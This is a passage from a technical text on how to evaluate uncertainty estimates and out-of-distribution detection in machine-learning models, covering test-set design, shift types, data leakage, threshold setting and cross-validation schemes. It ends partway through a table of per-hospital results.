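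Holding out classes from training creates new-class shift. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes a classifier that is trained on $c$ classes and then tested on inputs from both those classes and others. Every input from an unseen class has the label $c+1$, which the system can output only by abstaining. If the training classes are cows and camels, the correct label for a picture of a screwdriver is class 3. With this extra label, a single error rate can cover all the test inputs. Calling the screwdriver a camel counts as an error, and so does abstaining on a clear picture of a cow.

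On inputs from an unseen class, every answer that names a known class is wrong, so flagging unexpected inputs is the same as flagging errors. Success on this test does not carry over to inputs from a new scanner, where many predictions may still be right. The result also depends on which classes the evaluator holds out, because a horse is harder to tell from cows and camels than a screwdriver is. Evaluators can reduce this dependence by holding out different classes in turn.

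An evaluator can also hold out a combination of features. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes this for systems such as one that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's sideways offset from the centre of a runway and its angle to the runway. The evaluator picks an image at random, removes all images close to it in both offset and angle from the training set, trains a model on the rest and tests it on the removed images. The training set might then include aircraft far to the left and aircraft turned to the right, but none that are both.

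Valentin's example code repeats the procedure 20 times and requires performance to stay within 10% of performance on an ordinary random split. He proposes the procedure as a test of the predictions, but an evaluator could also record the uncertainty on the removed images. The shift is easy to overlook because each feature, taken alone, stays within its training range.

### Held-out sites and periods

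The evaluator imitates a move to a new hospital by reserving all the data from one site or device for testing. The evaluator imitates the passage of time by training on data from before a certain date and testing on later data. These test sets contain real changes, including ones the evaluator would not have thought of.

The drawback is that many things change together. A second hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and doctors who define urgent cases more strictly. The stricter definition is a conditional shift, so some of the model's apparent errors come from the difference in labelling.

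A single held-out site also can't show how much results vary between new sites. The eye-scan system's error rate differed widely between two unfamiliar makes of scanner, so testing on only one would have given a poor idea of the range. A held-out site can also produce too few failures to test the uncertainty estimate well. At the failure rate in the liver CT evaluation, 100 external scans would contain only about five. Similarly, a single held-out period can't show how much results vary between periods. The air-quality data that Lawal and colleagues used run from March 2004 to April 2005, so they include only one winter.

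### Artificial corruption at graded strength

Corruption adds noise, blur or other damage to ordinary test inputs at several strengths. As an example, Lawal and colleagues cite *Calibration, architecture, and distribution shift in predictive uncertainty estimation* (Šabanović and colleagues, 2026), which added random noise at graded strengths to the features of benchmark datasets. The evaluator already has the correct answers and can compare the same input at every strength, so differences between patients or scenes do not affect the comparison. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10% and then 30% while the average uncertainty stays the same, the uncertainty estimates do not reflect the increase in errors.

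Mild corruption is close to covariate shift, since a slightly grainy scan shows the same disease. Strong corruption removes information, and if blur hides every sign of the disease, even a perfect model would be uncertain. A rise in uncertainty at that strength may therefore come from noise in the data rather than from the model's lack of knowledge about such scans. Valentin suggests removing information deliberately, by obscuring individual features of ordinary images and labelling which ones are missing, to check whether a system detects that an image lacks the information needed for an answer.

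Artificial corruption may not resemble the changes that occur in use. Adding independent noise to each measurement can produce combinations of readings that no real machine would show, whereas a worn sensor shifts its readings in a consistent direction. Developers also often add noise and blur to training images to make models more robust, and test images corrupted in the same way are then not unexpected.

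### The shift ladder

Lawal and colleagues call their design a "shift ladder". For each of their seven engineering datasets, they chose a variable tied to a real decision about where to use a model, and split the training and test data along it in three increasingly severe ways. In the concrete dataset, where the task is to predict compressive strength, the variable is the specimen's age, because engineers approve mixes for long-term use based on early tests.

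**Random split.** The source is all rows up to a threshold, which is 28 days for concrete. A random 70% of these rows are for training and the other 30% are for testing.

**Soft shift.** Each row of the full dataset enters the source with a probability that falls as the variable rises:

$$\pi = \sigma(-1.5z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.5z}} .$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the variable exceeds its mean, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For the concrete data, $z$ is computed from the logarithm of the age. The rows left out of the source form the unexpected test set, or target. Both sets cover the full range of ages, but the target has more old specimens.

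| $z$ | Probability of entering the source | Probability of entering the target | Relative density ratio, $e^{1.5z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20.09 |

The last column follows from the rule. If $p(x)$ is the density of inputs in the full dataset, the source density is proportional to $p(x)\,\pi$ and the target density to $p(x)\,(1-\pi)$. Their ratio is therefore

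$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)} \propto \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = e^{1.5z} .$$

Importance weighting requires this ratio, and with soft shift the evaluator knows it up to a constant. The evaluator can therefore run a weighted method once with the exact weights and once with estimated ones, and so separate the harm caused by poor weight estimates from the harm caused by having too few relevant examples.

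**Hard shift.** The source contains all rows up to the threshold, and the target contains all rows above it. For concrete, the models train on specimens up to 28 days old, and the target is the 281 older ones. For a power plant, they train on the coolest 75% of hours and predict the output in the hottest 25% (2,388 hours). The random split uses the same source, so the evaluator can test one trained model on both expected and unexpected inputs. The soft shift has a different source, so it requires new models. Lawal and colleagues also tested those models on held-out rows from that source.

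In five of the datasets, the hard shift is an extrapolation because the variable is a model input and its training and test values do not overlap. The other two involve a change of regime. In one of them, the model predicts the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines from sensor readings. The training engines have a fault in the compressor, and the test group has faults in both the compressor and the fan. The fault type is not a model input. Both groups run under the same operating condition and their sensor readings overlap widely, so similar readings can correspond to different remaining lives in the two groups.

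The other case is the air-quality sensor, whose response to carbon monoxide changed over the winter. In both datasets, the inputs are familiar but the correct answers have changed, which is called conditional shift. Lawal and colleagues therefore report them separately where the difference matters.

The soft shift is also different for these two datasets. For the engines, the source includes every engine with only a compressor fault and a random 20% of the other group, so the new fault appears in training, but rarely. For the sensor, the rule uses the date, which is not an input, so seasonal changes and sensor ageing can still alter the relation between reading and gas. The density ratio formula then gives correct weights for dates but not for sensor readings.

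"Hard" describes how the data were separated, not how difficult the predictions become. The median error of the methods grew 1.4-fold for the power plant but 70-fold for a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls. Lawal and colleagues used one threshold per dataset and one steepness, 1.5, for the soft rule. They suggest that trying a range of values for both would turn the three steps into a curve of performance against severity.

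### Near and far OOD data

Researchers call unexpected inputs near or far according to how much they differ from the training data, but they draw the line in different places. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) associates "near" with inputs that have changed while the set of possible diagnoses has stayed the same. *DIsoN* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar medical images, applies the terms to tissue slides. Its near sets are six other slide domains with moderate shifts, each tested separately, and its far sets are two datasets from completely different medical applications.

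Far sets can make an uncertainty estimate look better than it is, because almost any estimate that responds to unusual inputs will separate their inputs from the expected ones. For example, suppose uncertainty estimates A and B are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on every set and a mean of 0 on expected inputs. For the AUC, unexpected inputs are the positive cases.

| Estimate | Mean on near set | AUC on near set | Mean on far set | AUC on far set |
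|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.64 | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.86 | 4.5 | 0.999 |

Both estimates look nearly perfect on the far set, but A is little better than guessing on the small changes in the near set, where B is much more useful. If an evaluator averages the results over several far sets and one near set, the score will barely show A's weakness.

Far sets are also of little use for studying errors. If a skin-lesion classifier is tested on chest X-rays, every diagnosis it can give is wrong, so the evaluator cannot check whether uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Far sets are still worth including where gross mistakes can happen, such as a clerk uploading the wrong examination. For a new scanner or a new group of patients, near sets are more relevant, and the model makes both right and wrong predictions on them.

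### Expected inputs in the unexpected set

An OOD set is contaminated when some of its inputs are expected. A set from another hospital might include patients scanned on the same device as the training patients. The turbofan test group includes compressor faults, which the training engines also had, so some of its readings may also be expected.

Contamination puts a ceiling on the OOD detection score. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the unexpected set follows the same distribution as the expected inputs, and an estimate separates the truly unexpected inputs from the expected ones with an AUC of $A$. No estimate can separate inputs that come from the same distribution, so those contribute an AUC of 0.5, and the measured value is

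$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + 0.5\,c .$$

With 20% contamination, a perfect estimate gets 0.9. An evaluator who doesn't know that the unexpected set contains expected inputs would count the estimate's correct low uncertainty on them as a mistake. The difference in error rate between the expected and unexpected sets also shrinks. If the model is wrong on 5% of expected inputs and 40% of truly unexpected ones, its error rate on the contaminated set is $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 5 = 33\%$.

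The soft shift deliberately mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since 18% of the rows one standard deviation below the mean go into the target. An average over that target can hide poor performance on the least familiar inputs, so Lawal and colleagues also divide each test set into groups and report the interval coverage of the worst group. For concrete, they use four age bands to check whether coverage falls as specimens get older. They leave out any group with fewer than 15 test points because its coverage would be too imprecise.

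Evaluators can reduce contamination by inspecting the inputs or checking records such as the make of scanner. They should not use the model's own uncertainty to remove inputs that look ordinary, because that would also remove the unexpected inputs to which the model gives low uncertainty, including the silent failures.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

The two sets can also differ in a feature unrelated to the task. If every unexpected image contains a ruler, an uncertainty estimate can separate the sets by responding to the ruler, so a high score is weak evidence that it would respond to an unfamiliar disease.

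Anthony and Kamnitsas used such marks as the stated difference between expected and unexpected images. They sorted photographs of skin lesions by hand into those with and without a ruler, and breast ultrasound images into those with and without written annotations. They trained networks on 90% of the images without the mark, kept the other 10% as the expected test set, and used the images with the mark as the unexpected test set. The table gives the number of images before the 90:10 split, and "nevus" in the table means a mole.

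| Image type | Class | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Nevus | 832 (59%) | 148 (59%) |
| Skin | Not nevus | 571 (41%) | 102 (41%) |
| Ultrasound | Normal | 126 (23%) | 7 (3%) |
| Ultrasound | Benign | 269 (49%) | 168 (74%) |
| Ultrasound | Malignant | 157 (28%) | 53 (23%) |

The two sets of skin images have the same mix of classes, so the mix cannot explain a difference in errors between them. The ultrasound sets have different mixes because few annotated images show normal tissue. If the model's error rate is higher or lower on normal tissue than on benign growths, its overall error rate would differ between the sets even if the annotations had no effect. The expected ultrasound test set is also small, at about 55 images.

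To measure the effect of the mark itself, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited all 478 marked images. They outlined each ruler or annotation pixel by pixel, replaced it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They decided against a generative model because it might have introduced a new artefact or changed the correct diagnosis. The edited image only approximates what the camera or scanner would have recorded without the mark, but it allows a comparison of images with and without the mark for the same patient and lesion.

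In the comparison, the networks diagnosed some images correctly only with the mark and others only without it. A mark could also produce predictions as confident as those on familiar images. As one explanation, Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that the mark may resemble a pattern the network had learned to associate with a diagnosis.

These accidental successes can distort a test of failure detection. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the predictions with the lowest class probabilities, accuracy on the rest improved. But a larger share of the remaining predictions on marked images than before were correct only because of the mark. Without the edited images, an evaluator would have counted them as evidence that the confidence was justified. The same confident predictions could be wrong at another clinic that used rulers mainly on a different kind of lesion.

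### The dispute over what counts as OOD

The ruler images also raise the question of whether an input is OOD because it looks different or because the model performs poorly on it. Researchers often define OOD data by the distribution of the inputs. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz treat epistemic uncertainty as a reflection of how atypical an input is, and say it should be high wherever the training data are sparse.

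Valentin argues that distance from the training data is the wrong criterion for safety-critical systems. He imagines a runway image with an eagle in one corner. The training data contained no eagles, so the image could not have come from the training distribution, but a good model should still estimate the aircraft's position correctly. He also thinks it is extremely difficult to define when such an image is "close enough" to the training data by comparing pixels.

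He also considers describing the expected inputs in words, for instance as runway approaches in clear weather at 300 to 3,000 feet, at least 20 minutes from dawn or dusk. Someone could always add another condition, so it is unclear when the description would be complete. Even a precise description would not guarantee good performance, because no finite training set covers every input that fits it.

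Valentin's alternative definition refers to a whole collection of models, obtained by repeating the training with different random seeds, network designs, samples of the data or settings. An input is in-distribution if it meets three conditions:

- A correct answer exists.
- The models' uncertainty is very likely to be well calibrated or to give good interval coverage.
- The models' predictions are close to one another.

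Every other input is OOD. A picture of a cat is OOD for the runway system because it has no correct position, while the eagle image is in-distribution if the models handle it well. Using many models prevents an input from counting as in-distribution just because one network happened to get it right.

The choice of definition can change which estimate performs best. Anthony and Kamnitsas compared 16 estimates, including the probability of the chosen class and the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the network's features for an image are from those of the nearest training class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The table gives the AUC of both estimates for one of their networks, first for telling marked from unmarked images and then for telling wrong diagnoses from right ones.

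| Images | Estimate | AUC for marked images | AUC for wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Class probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis score | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound | Class probability | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Ultrasound | Mahalanobis score | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis score is the better choice for both types of image if OOD is defined by appearance. For detecting unreliable predictions, the class probability is better on ultrasound images, and there is little reason to prefer either estimate on skin images. No value in the last column is high, so neither estimate would reliably warn of wrong diagnoses.

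If unexpected inputs are defined by their appearance or origin, the evaluator can assemble the test set before running any model. Every developer can then use the same set, and the choice of inputs doesn't predetermine how well a model does on errors or uncertainty. The drawback is that the set may include harmless changes such as the eagle. If the evaluator scores only OOD detection, an uncertainty estimate scores higher for flagging these changes, even though each flag would cause a needless review.

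Valentin's definition avoids rewarding those flags, but it is hard to use for choosing test inputs. Calibration and coverage describe groups of predictions, so an evaluator cannot check the second condition on a single image. The same image could also be in-distribution for one developer's models and OOD for another's, so they would need different test sets. More seriously, the definition partly determines the test results. If the evaluator puts only inputs with well-calibrated uncertainty into the in-distribution set, calibration on that set is bound to look good. If the evaluator selects OOD inputs because the models disagree on them, an ensemble's disagreement on that set is bound to be high, and the set will omit inputs on which all the models agree and are wrong.

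An evaluator can keep the practical advantage by choosing inputs according to a stated difference, then using the correct answers to check which ones the model gets right. In the runway example, the test set would consist of images with birds, whether or not the model's predictions on them are accurate. Low uncertainty would count for the estimate where the predicted position was accurate and against it where it was not.

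## Keeping training, tuning and testing apart

Even a well-chosen OOD test set loses its value if developers use it while building the system. Evaluators guard against this by dividing the data into separate sets before training starts and limiting which decisions developers may base on each set.

### The five sets

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that diagnoses disease from scans. Its own device produces the expected inputs. As unexpected inputs, it has scans with artificial blur and scans from another make of device. It could divide the data like this, with no patient in more than one set:

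| Set | Contents | Decisions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,000 patients, own device | The model's weights and the scaling of its inputs |
| ID validation | 1,000 patients, own device | The model's settings, when to stop training, and the threshold for flagging |
| ID test | 1,000 patients, own device | None |
| OOD validation (optional) | 300 patients, blurred scans | The choice of uncertainty estimate and its settings |
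| OOD test | 400 patients, another make of device | None |

Repeated tuning can fit the settings to the ID validation patients, so the model's uncertainty may be lower for them than for new patients. A threshold based on the same patients would then flag more new cases than intended. To avoid this, developers can reserve some of the validation patients, often called the calibration set, only for setting the threshold.

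Routine data preparation can also leak information from the test set. Lawal and colleagues rescaled their engineering measurements using the mean and spread of the training rows only. If they had included the test rows, the unexpected inputs would have influenced the models before the test.

One of their 12 methods does use the test inputs, without the correct answers. It estimates importance weights by training a classifier to tell these inputs from the training inputs. The test is fair for a user who can collect a batch of inputs before needing any predictions, but not for one who needs a prediction for each input as it arrives.

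### Fixing the threshold

In the hospital example, the developer could set a threshold for flagging scans in four steps:

1. Run the finished model on the 1,000 ID validation patients.
2. Sort their uncertainty values from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 950th value, say 0.31, as the threshold. This is the 95th percentile.
4. Freeze the model and the threshold, then flag every patient in both test sets whose uncertainty exceeds 0.31.

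The results might look like this:

| | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 400 |
| Flagged | 54 (5.4%) | 140 (35%) |
| Wrong diagnoses | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong and flagged | 20 | 78 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 30 | 42 |

The uncertainty estimate responds to the unfamiliar device, and the threshold catches 65% of the errors there, compared with 40% on the familiar one. But doctors would act on the unflagged diagnoses, and these are about five times as likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar device (42 of 260 patients, or 16%) as on the familiar one (30 of 946, or 3%).

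The threshold has to stay the same for both test sets. If the developer recalculated the 95th percentile on the OOD test set, the new threshold would flag 5% of those patients however uncertain the model was about them. The 95th percentile is a convention, and a hospital with enough staff to review 10% of its ordinary cases could use the 90th instead.

The precision of the threshold depends on the number of validation patients. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ validation values, new ID inputs are exchangeable with the validation inputs and there are no ties, then the chance of flagging a new ID input is

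$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 950$, this gives an average rate of 5.1% over possible validation sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points between sets. With 100 patients and $k = 95$, the standard deviation is about 2.3 points. The Covid-19 study mentioned earlier had only four validation scans, so even a threshold at the highest of the four values would flag one in five new ID scans on average. The formula does not apply to unexpected inputs, so the evaluator has to measure the rate for them.

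### Tuning on the OOD test set

Suppose a developer tries ten uncertainty estimates on the OOD test set and reports the best result. If all ten have a true AUC of 0.70 and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03, picking the highest of the ten measurements will raise the reported AUC to about 0.75 on average, even though none of the estimates is better than the others.

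A larger OOD test set would reduce this error but leave a more serious problem. If the other make of scanner adds a dark border to its images, tuning will favour an estimate that responds to dark borders. That estimate will also do well on further images from that scanner, but perhaps not on images from a third make. Tuning on the OOD test set therefore defeats its purpose, which was to represent inputs the developer had not prepared for.

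Developers can also tune on the test set indirectly. Many papers on OOD detection use the same few public datasets, so a developer who picks a method for its published scores has partly chosen it for doing well on those datasets. A good result on them is then weak evidence that the method works on anything else.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, examined what happens when the OOD data for tuning and testing come from different datasets. Their procedure, called OD-test, works as follows:

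1. Train a model on the training part of a source dataset.
2. Choose the threshold, or any other parameters, that best separate the source's validation images from a second dataset.
3. Measure how accurately the result separates the source's test images from a third dataset.
4. Repeat with other choices of datasets and average the accuracy.

The researchers used seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to colour photographs, and random noise. For each method, they ran 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests, which used the same pair of datasets for tuning and testing. The expected and unexpected images had equal weight, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

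A neural network trained directly to distinguish the source images from those in the second dataset was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% on a third. In general, the ordinary test overestimated accuracy most for methods with many adjustable parameters. A threshold on the class probability has only one number to adjust, so it is less able to fit the peculiarities of the second dataset.

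Neither Monte Carlo dropout nor a deep ensemble of five networks was reliable in OD-test. On the larger and more varied images, the best method averaged below 80% accuracy. These results come from 2018 networks, and the 308 combinations reuse the same few datasets. OD-test measures only out-of-distribution detection, not failure detection.

### A later test on medical images

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, applied the same separation to chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. They reused Shafaei and colleagues' code for the methods both papers tested. They divided unexpected inputs into images unrelated to the task, incorrectly prepared images, and images of diseases absent from the training data.

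For frontal chest X-rays, Cao and colleagues used 14 groups of unrelated images, such as handwritten digits and X-rays of other body parts. They picked three groups at random for tuning and tested on the other 11. They also used four groups of incorrectly prepared images and four groups of unseen diseases, in each case keeping one for tuning and three for testing.

The ranking of methods was almost the opposite of the one in the earlier paper. A simple binary classifier, which had done badly on a third dataset in OD-test, was now the best on average. Cao and colleagues suspect that it generalised better because they tuned it on three groups instead of one, and they found that the leading methods performed more similarly as they added groups. They attribute the difference in rankings to the data and tasks. Shafaei and colleagues had trained a whole network to separate the datasets, while Cao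 and colleagues trained a classifier on features from the existing diagnosis network, which may have left it less room to overfit.

No method detected unseen diseases in chest X-rays significantly more accurately than guessing. The task network had trained on 10 of 14 conditions, and the other four, including enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, served as the unexpected inputs. Tuning on one of these four did not enable any method to detect the other three.

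Cao and colleagues call it "overly optimistic" to tune and test on parts of the same OOD dataset. Their benchmark follows the design of OD-test and does not include such a test, so it does not show whether the drop in accuracy would be as large for medical images. The reversed rankings are a reason to test a method on data from its intended field.

The kind of shift also matters within one field. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reports that the G-ODIN method was nearly perfect at detecting MRI scans from a different patient population or scanner, but scored worst of all the methods on the other types of shift. A developer who tuned on one scanner change and tested on another would have missed this weakness.

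### Training on some unexpected inputs

Outlier exposure means training a model on some OOD examples so that it learns to be uncertain about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed it for several types of model. For a classifier, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{exposure}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log f_c(x')\right],$$

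where $f_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ for input $x$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards correct answers on expected inputs. The second is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for equal probabilities and 4.15 if one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each.

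This method needs a separate OOD training set, called the exposure set, which must not overlap with the OOD validation or test sets. For most of their image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took the exposure set from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They removed all images that also appeared in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs that they used as expected or unexpected data in different experiments. They chose $\lambda$ with separate OOD validation sets and used the same value for every test set. Some earlier developers had tuned their detectors on each test distribution, so Hendrycks and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable.

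The table gives the percentage of expected images wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unexpected ones. Each value is an average over several OOD test sets.

| Expected images | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5 | 28.2 |

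This measure is useful for comparing detectors, but it sets the threshold on the OOD test images. A hospital could not do this for a scanner it had never encountered, so it would have to base its threshold on ID data, as in the earlier example.

Exposure helped even when the test images were very different from the exposure set. Exposure to natural photographs cut the house-number classifier's false alarm rate from 11.4% to 0.3% when the unexpected images were icons such as emojis. More variety in the exposure set also helped. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5 out of 100 on detection (area under the precision-recall curve) after exposure to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, and 85.1 after exposure to 30. Exposure to expected images with added noise did not help with new kinds of input, because the network just learned to recognise the noise.

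Removing identical images does not guarantee that the exposure and test sets differ in kind. A huge web collection may include many images of streets and bedrooms that resemble those in an OOD test set of scenes, so some of the improvement on scenes may come from training on similar images. The result for emojis is harder to explain this way.

Ordinary photographs may be less useful as exposure data in specialised fields. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative as exposure data for MVTec-AD, a dataset for finding defects in manufactured products. It also explains that a classifier trained to separate normal data from exposure data generalises well if the exposure data fully represent the anomalies, but not if they are skewed towards certain kinds.

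Papers are also hard to compare because researchers have stopped using 80 Million Tiny Images, which contained offensive and prejudicial pictures. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses 300,000 images from a cleaned subset of that dataset for outlier exposure and keeps its OOD datasets for testing only.

### Splitting by patient, site or machine

Two scans of the same patient usually resemble each other more than scans of different patients do. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model may do well by recognising features of that patient. Its low uncertainty may then be justified for that patient but not for a new one. Evaluators avoid this by keeping all the data from one patient in the same set. For the same reason, they keep data from one machine together if the model will be used on new machines, and data from one hospital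 together if it will be used at new hospitals.

Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this rule on their remaining-life predictions for simulated jet engines. Each row of the data describes one engine at one point in its life. One of the methods, split conformal prediction, makes 95% intervals in three steps:

1. Train a model on 80% of the training data.
2. Use it to make predictions for the other 20%, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
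3. Find the value that about 95% of these errors do not exceed, and extend every new interval by that amount on either side of the prediction.

If the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, the intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average. Lawal and colleagues first calibrated on whole engines, then repeated the experiment with randomly chosen rows, so that one engine could have rows in both the 80% used for training and the calibration set. Both experiments tested on engines the model had not seen, and otherwise used the same data splits and tuned settings.

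They also tested three related methods whose intervals vary in width between inputs. The table gives coverage for new engines from the training source. The worst band is the range of remaining life with the lowest coverage.

| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random rows | Worst band, whole engines | Worst band, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
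| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

With random rows, split conformal prediction missed the true value for 10% of test points instead of 4%, and for 22% instead of 10% in the worst band. Its intervals were also about a quarter narrower. The model makes smaller errors on engines it has trained on, so intervals based on those errors were too narrow for new engines. Coverage under hard shift also fell, from 0.94 to 0.88, but Lawal and colleagues had only five runs for that comparison and the difference was not statistically significant.

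A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose each engine has its own offset, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and each row has independent noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. If the model has learned the offsets of the training engines, its calibration errors contain only the noise, and the 95% interval extends $1.96\,\sigma_r$ on either side of the prediction. For a new engine, the error also includes an unknown offset, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. If all the errors are normally distributed, coverage falls from 95% to about 90% even if $\sigma_e$ is only two-thirds of $\sigma_r$.

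Splitting by unit leaves fewer independent examples. If slices from the same patient have similar uncertainty, a threshold set on a thousand scan slices from 20 patients is hardly more precise than one based on 20 values. The right unit depends on how people will use the model. If an airline will only monitor engines that are already in the training data, the evaluator can train on each engine's earlier cycles and test on its later ones.

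### Cross-validation with unexpected classes

A single division of the data depends on which patients or classes happened to fall into each set. Rotating the test set, as cross-validation does, reduces this dependence, but ordinary random folds would mix unexpected classes into the training data. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues keep the rotation but treat expected and unexpected data differently. Their procedure is called DCV-ROOD, short for dual cross-validation for robust out-of-distribution detection:

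1. Divide the classes into ID classes and OOD classes, or use one dataset for each.
2. Divide the ID examples into $K$ stratified folds, which means that every fold has about the same mix of classes as the whole ID dataset.
3. Divide the OOD classes into $K$ groups, with all examples of a class in the same group.
4. Pair each ID fold with an OOD group.
5. Set one pair aside and train on the other ID folds. If the method uses outlier exposure, train on the other OOD groups too.
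6. Test on the pair set aside, then repeat for every other pair and average the results.

With ten OOD classes and five folds, each test includes two OOD classes that the model has not trained on. Methods without outlier exposure never train on OOD data, so they could use ordinary folds, but grouped folds let the evaluator compare them with exposure methods on the same test sets.

Classes often belong to broader categories, and this affects how hard the test is. Suppose a model identifies dog and cat breeds. If all the OOD classes are birds, they form a far set, and testing on them shows little about how the model handles an unfamiliar dog breed. DCV-ROOD therefore takes a fixed share of the classes in each category as OOD. With ten dog breeds, ten cat breeds and a share of 40%, the model trains on six breeds of each animal and treats the other four as OOD. With four folds, each test includes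 one unfamiliar dog breed and one unfamiliar cat breed.

If the model only has to tell dogs from cats, the breeds are subclasses of the ID classes. DCV-ROOD then spreads every breed across all the ID folds, so that the model doesn't flag a Shih Tzu just because the training folds contained none. This makes the estimate for expected inputs more stable, but it also removes a realistic kind of unexpected input. A medical model may well encounter a subtype of a known disease that was missing from its training data. An evaluator concerned about this should deliberately hold out some subtypes.

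### How well the adapted folds work

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked whether DCV-ROOD gives the same conclusions as a much longer experiment, which averaged results over 100 random divisions of the data. They tested eight OOD detectors on 11 pairs of ID and OOD data, with and without outlier exposure, and ran DCV-ROOD ten times for the comparison.

For each pair of detectors whose results differed significantly in the reference, they counted how many of the ten DCV-ROOD runs also found a significant difference. The agreement score is the average count, so 10 is perfect. The highest score was 9.86, for the share of OOD inputs detected when 5% of ID inputs are wrongly flagged, with a significance threshold of $p \le 0.1$. Other measures and the stricter threshold of $p \le 0.05$ gave scores between 8.0 and 9.84.

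DCV-ROOD also found significant differences between some pairs of detectors that did not differ significantly in the reference. For the measure with the highest score, this happened in an average of 1.0 of the ten runs per such pair. At the stricter threshold, the average rose to 2.0, and one pair differed in nine of the ten runs. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues suggest that some of these differences may be real but undetected in the reference.

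The reference and DCV-ROOD use the same datasets, so the high agreement shows that rotation is a good substitute for many random divisions of those datasets, but not that the conclusions would hold for other kinds of unexpected input. The table illustrates this difference with the reference results for outlier exposure. It gives the percentage of OOD images detected at a 5% false alarm rate by one of the detectors, which uses an energy score calculated from the network's raw outputs.

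| ID data | OOD data | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 33 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten letters | 18 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 27 |
| Some classes of CIFAR-100 | Other classes of CIFAR-100 | 34 | 36 |

In each row, the test classes were absent from the exposure data but came from the same OOD dataset. A network exposed to the letters A to T, for example, could flag U to Z because they are handwriting, without having learned anything about unfamiliar objects in general. In the last row, the expected and unexpected images come from the same collection of photographs, so the network can't use style to tell them apart, and exposure hardly helped. Separating the OOD data by class is therefore not enough to show how a model trained with exposure will handle a new kind of input. The test images should also come from a different dataset,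 as in OD-test.

### Leaving out one group at a time

Leave-one-group-out testing applies the same rotation to whole hospitals, machines or periods. With five hospitals, the evaluator trains a model on some of the patients from four, holds out the rest of their patients for the ID validation and ID test sets, and uses the fifth hospital as the OOD test set. The evaluator repeats this with each other hospital left out, each time training a new model and setting a new threshold from the ID validation patients.

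In DCV-ROOD, a class is either ID or OOD throughout. In leave-one-group-out testing, every hospital is unexpected once and expected in the other four rounds. The method suits shifts between sites, where the possible diagnoses stay the same and the evaluator can check which predictions are wrong. The results might look like this:

| Hospital left out | Wrong predictions | Flagged | Share flagged |
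|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| B | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| C | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| D | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| E | 15 | 12 | 80% |

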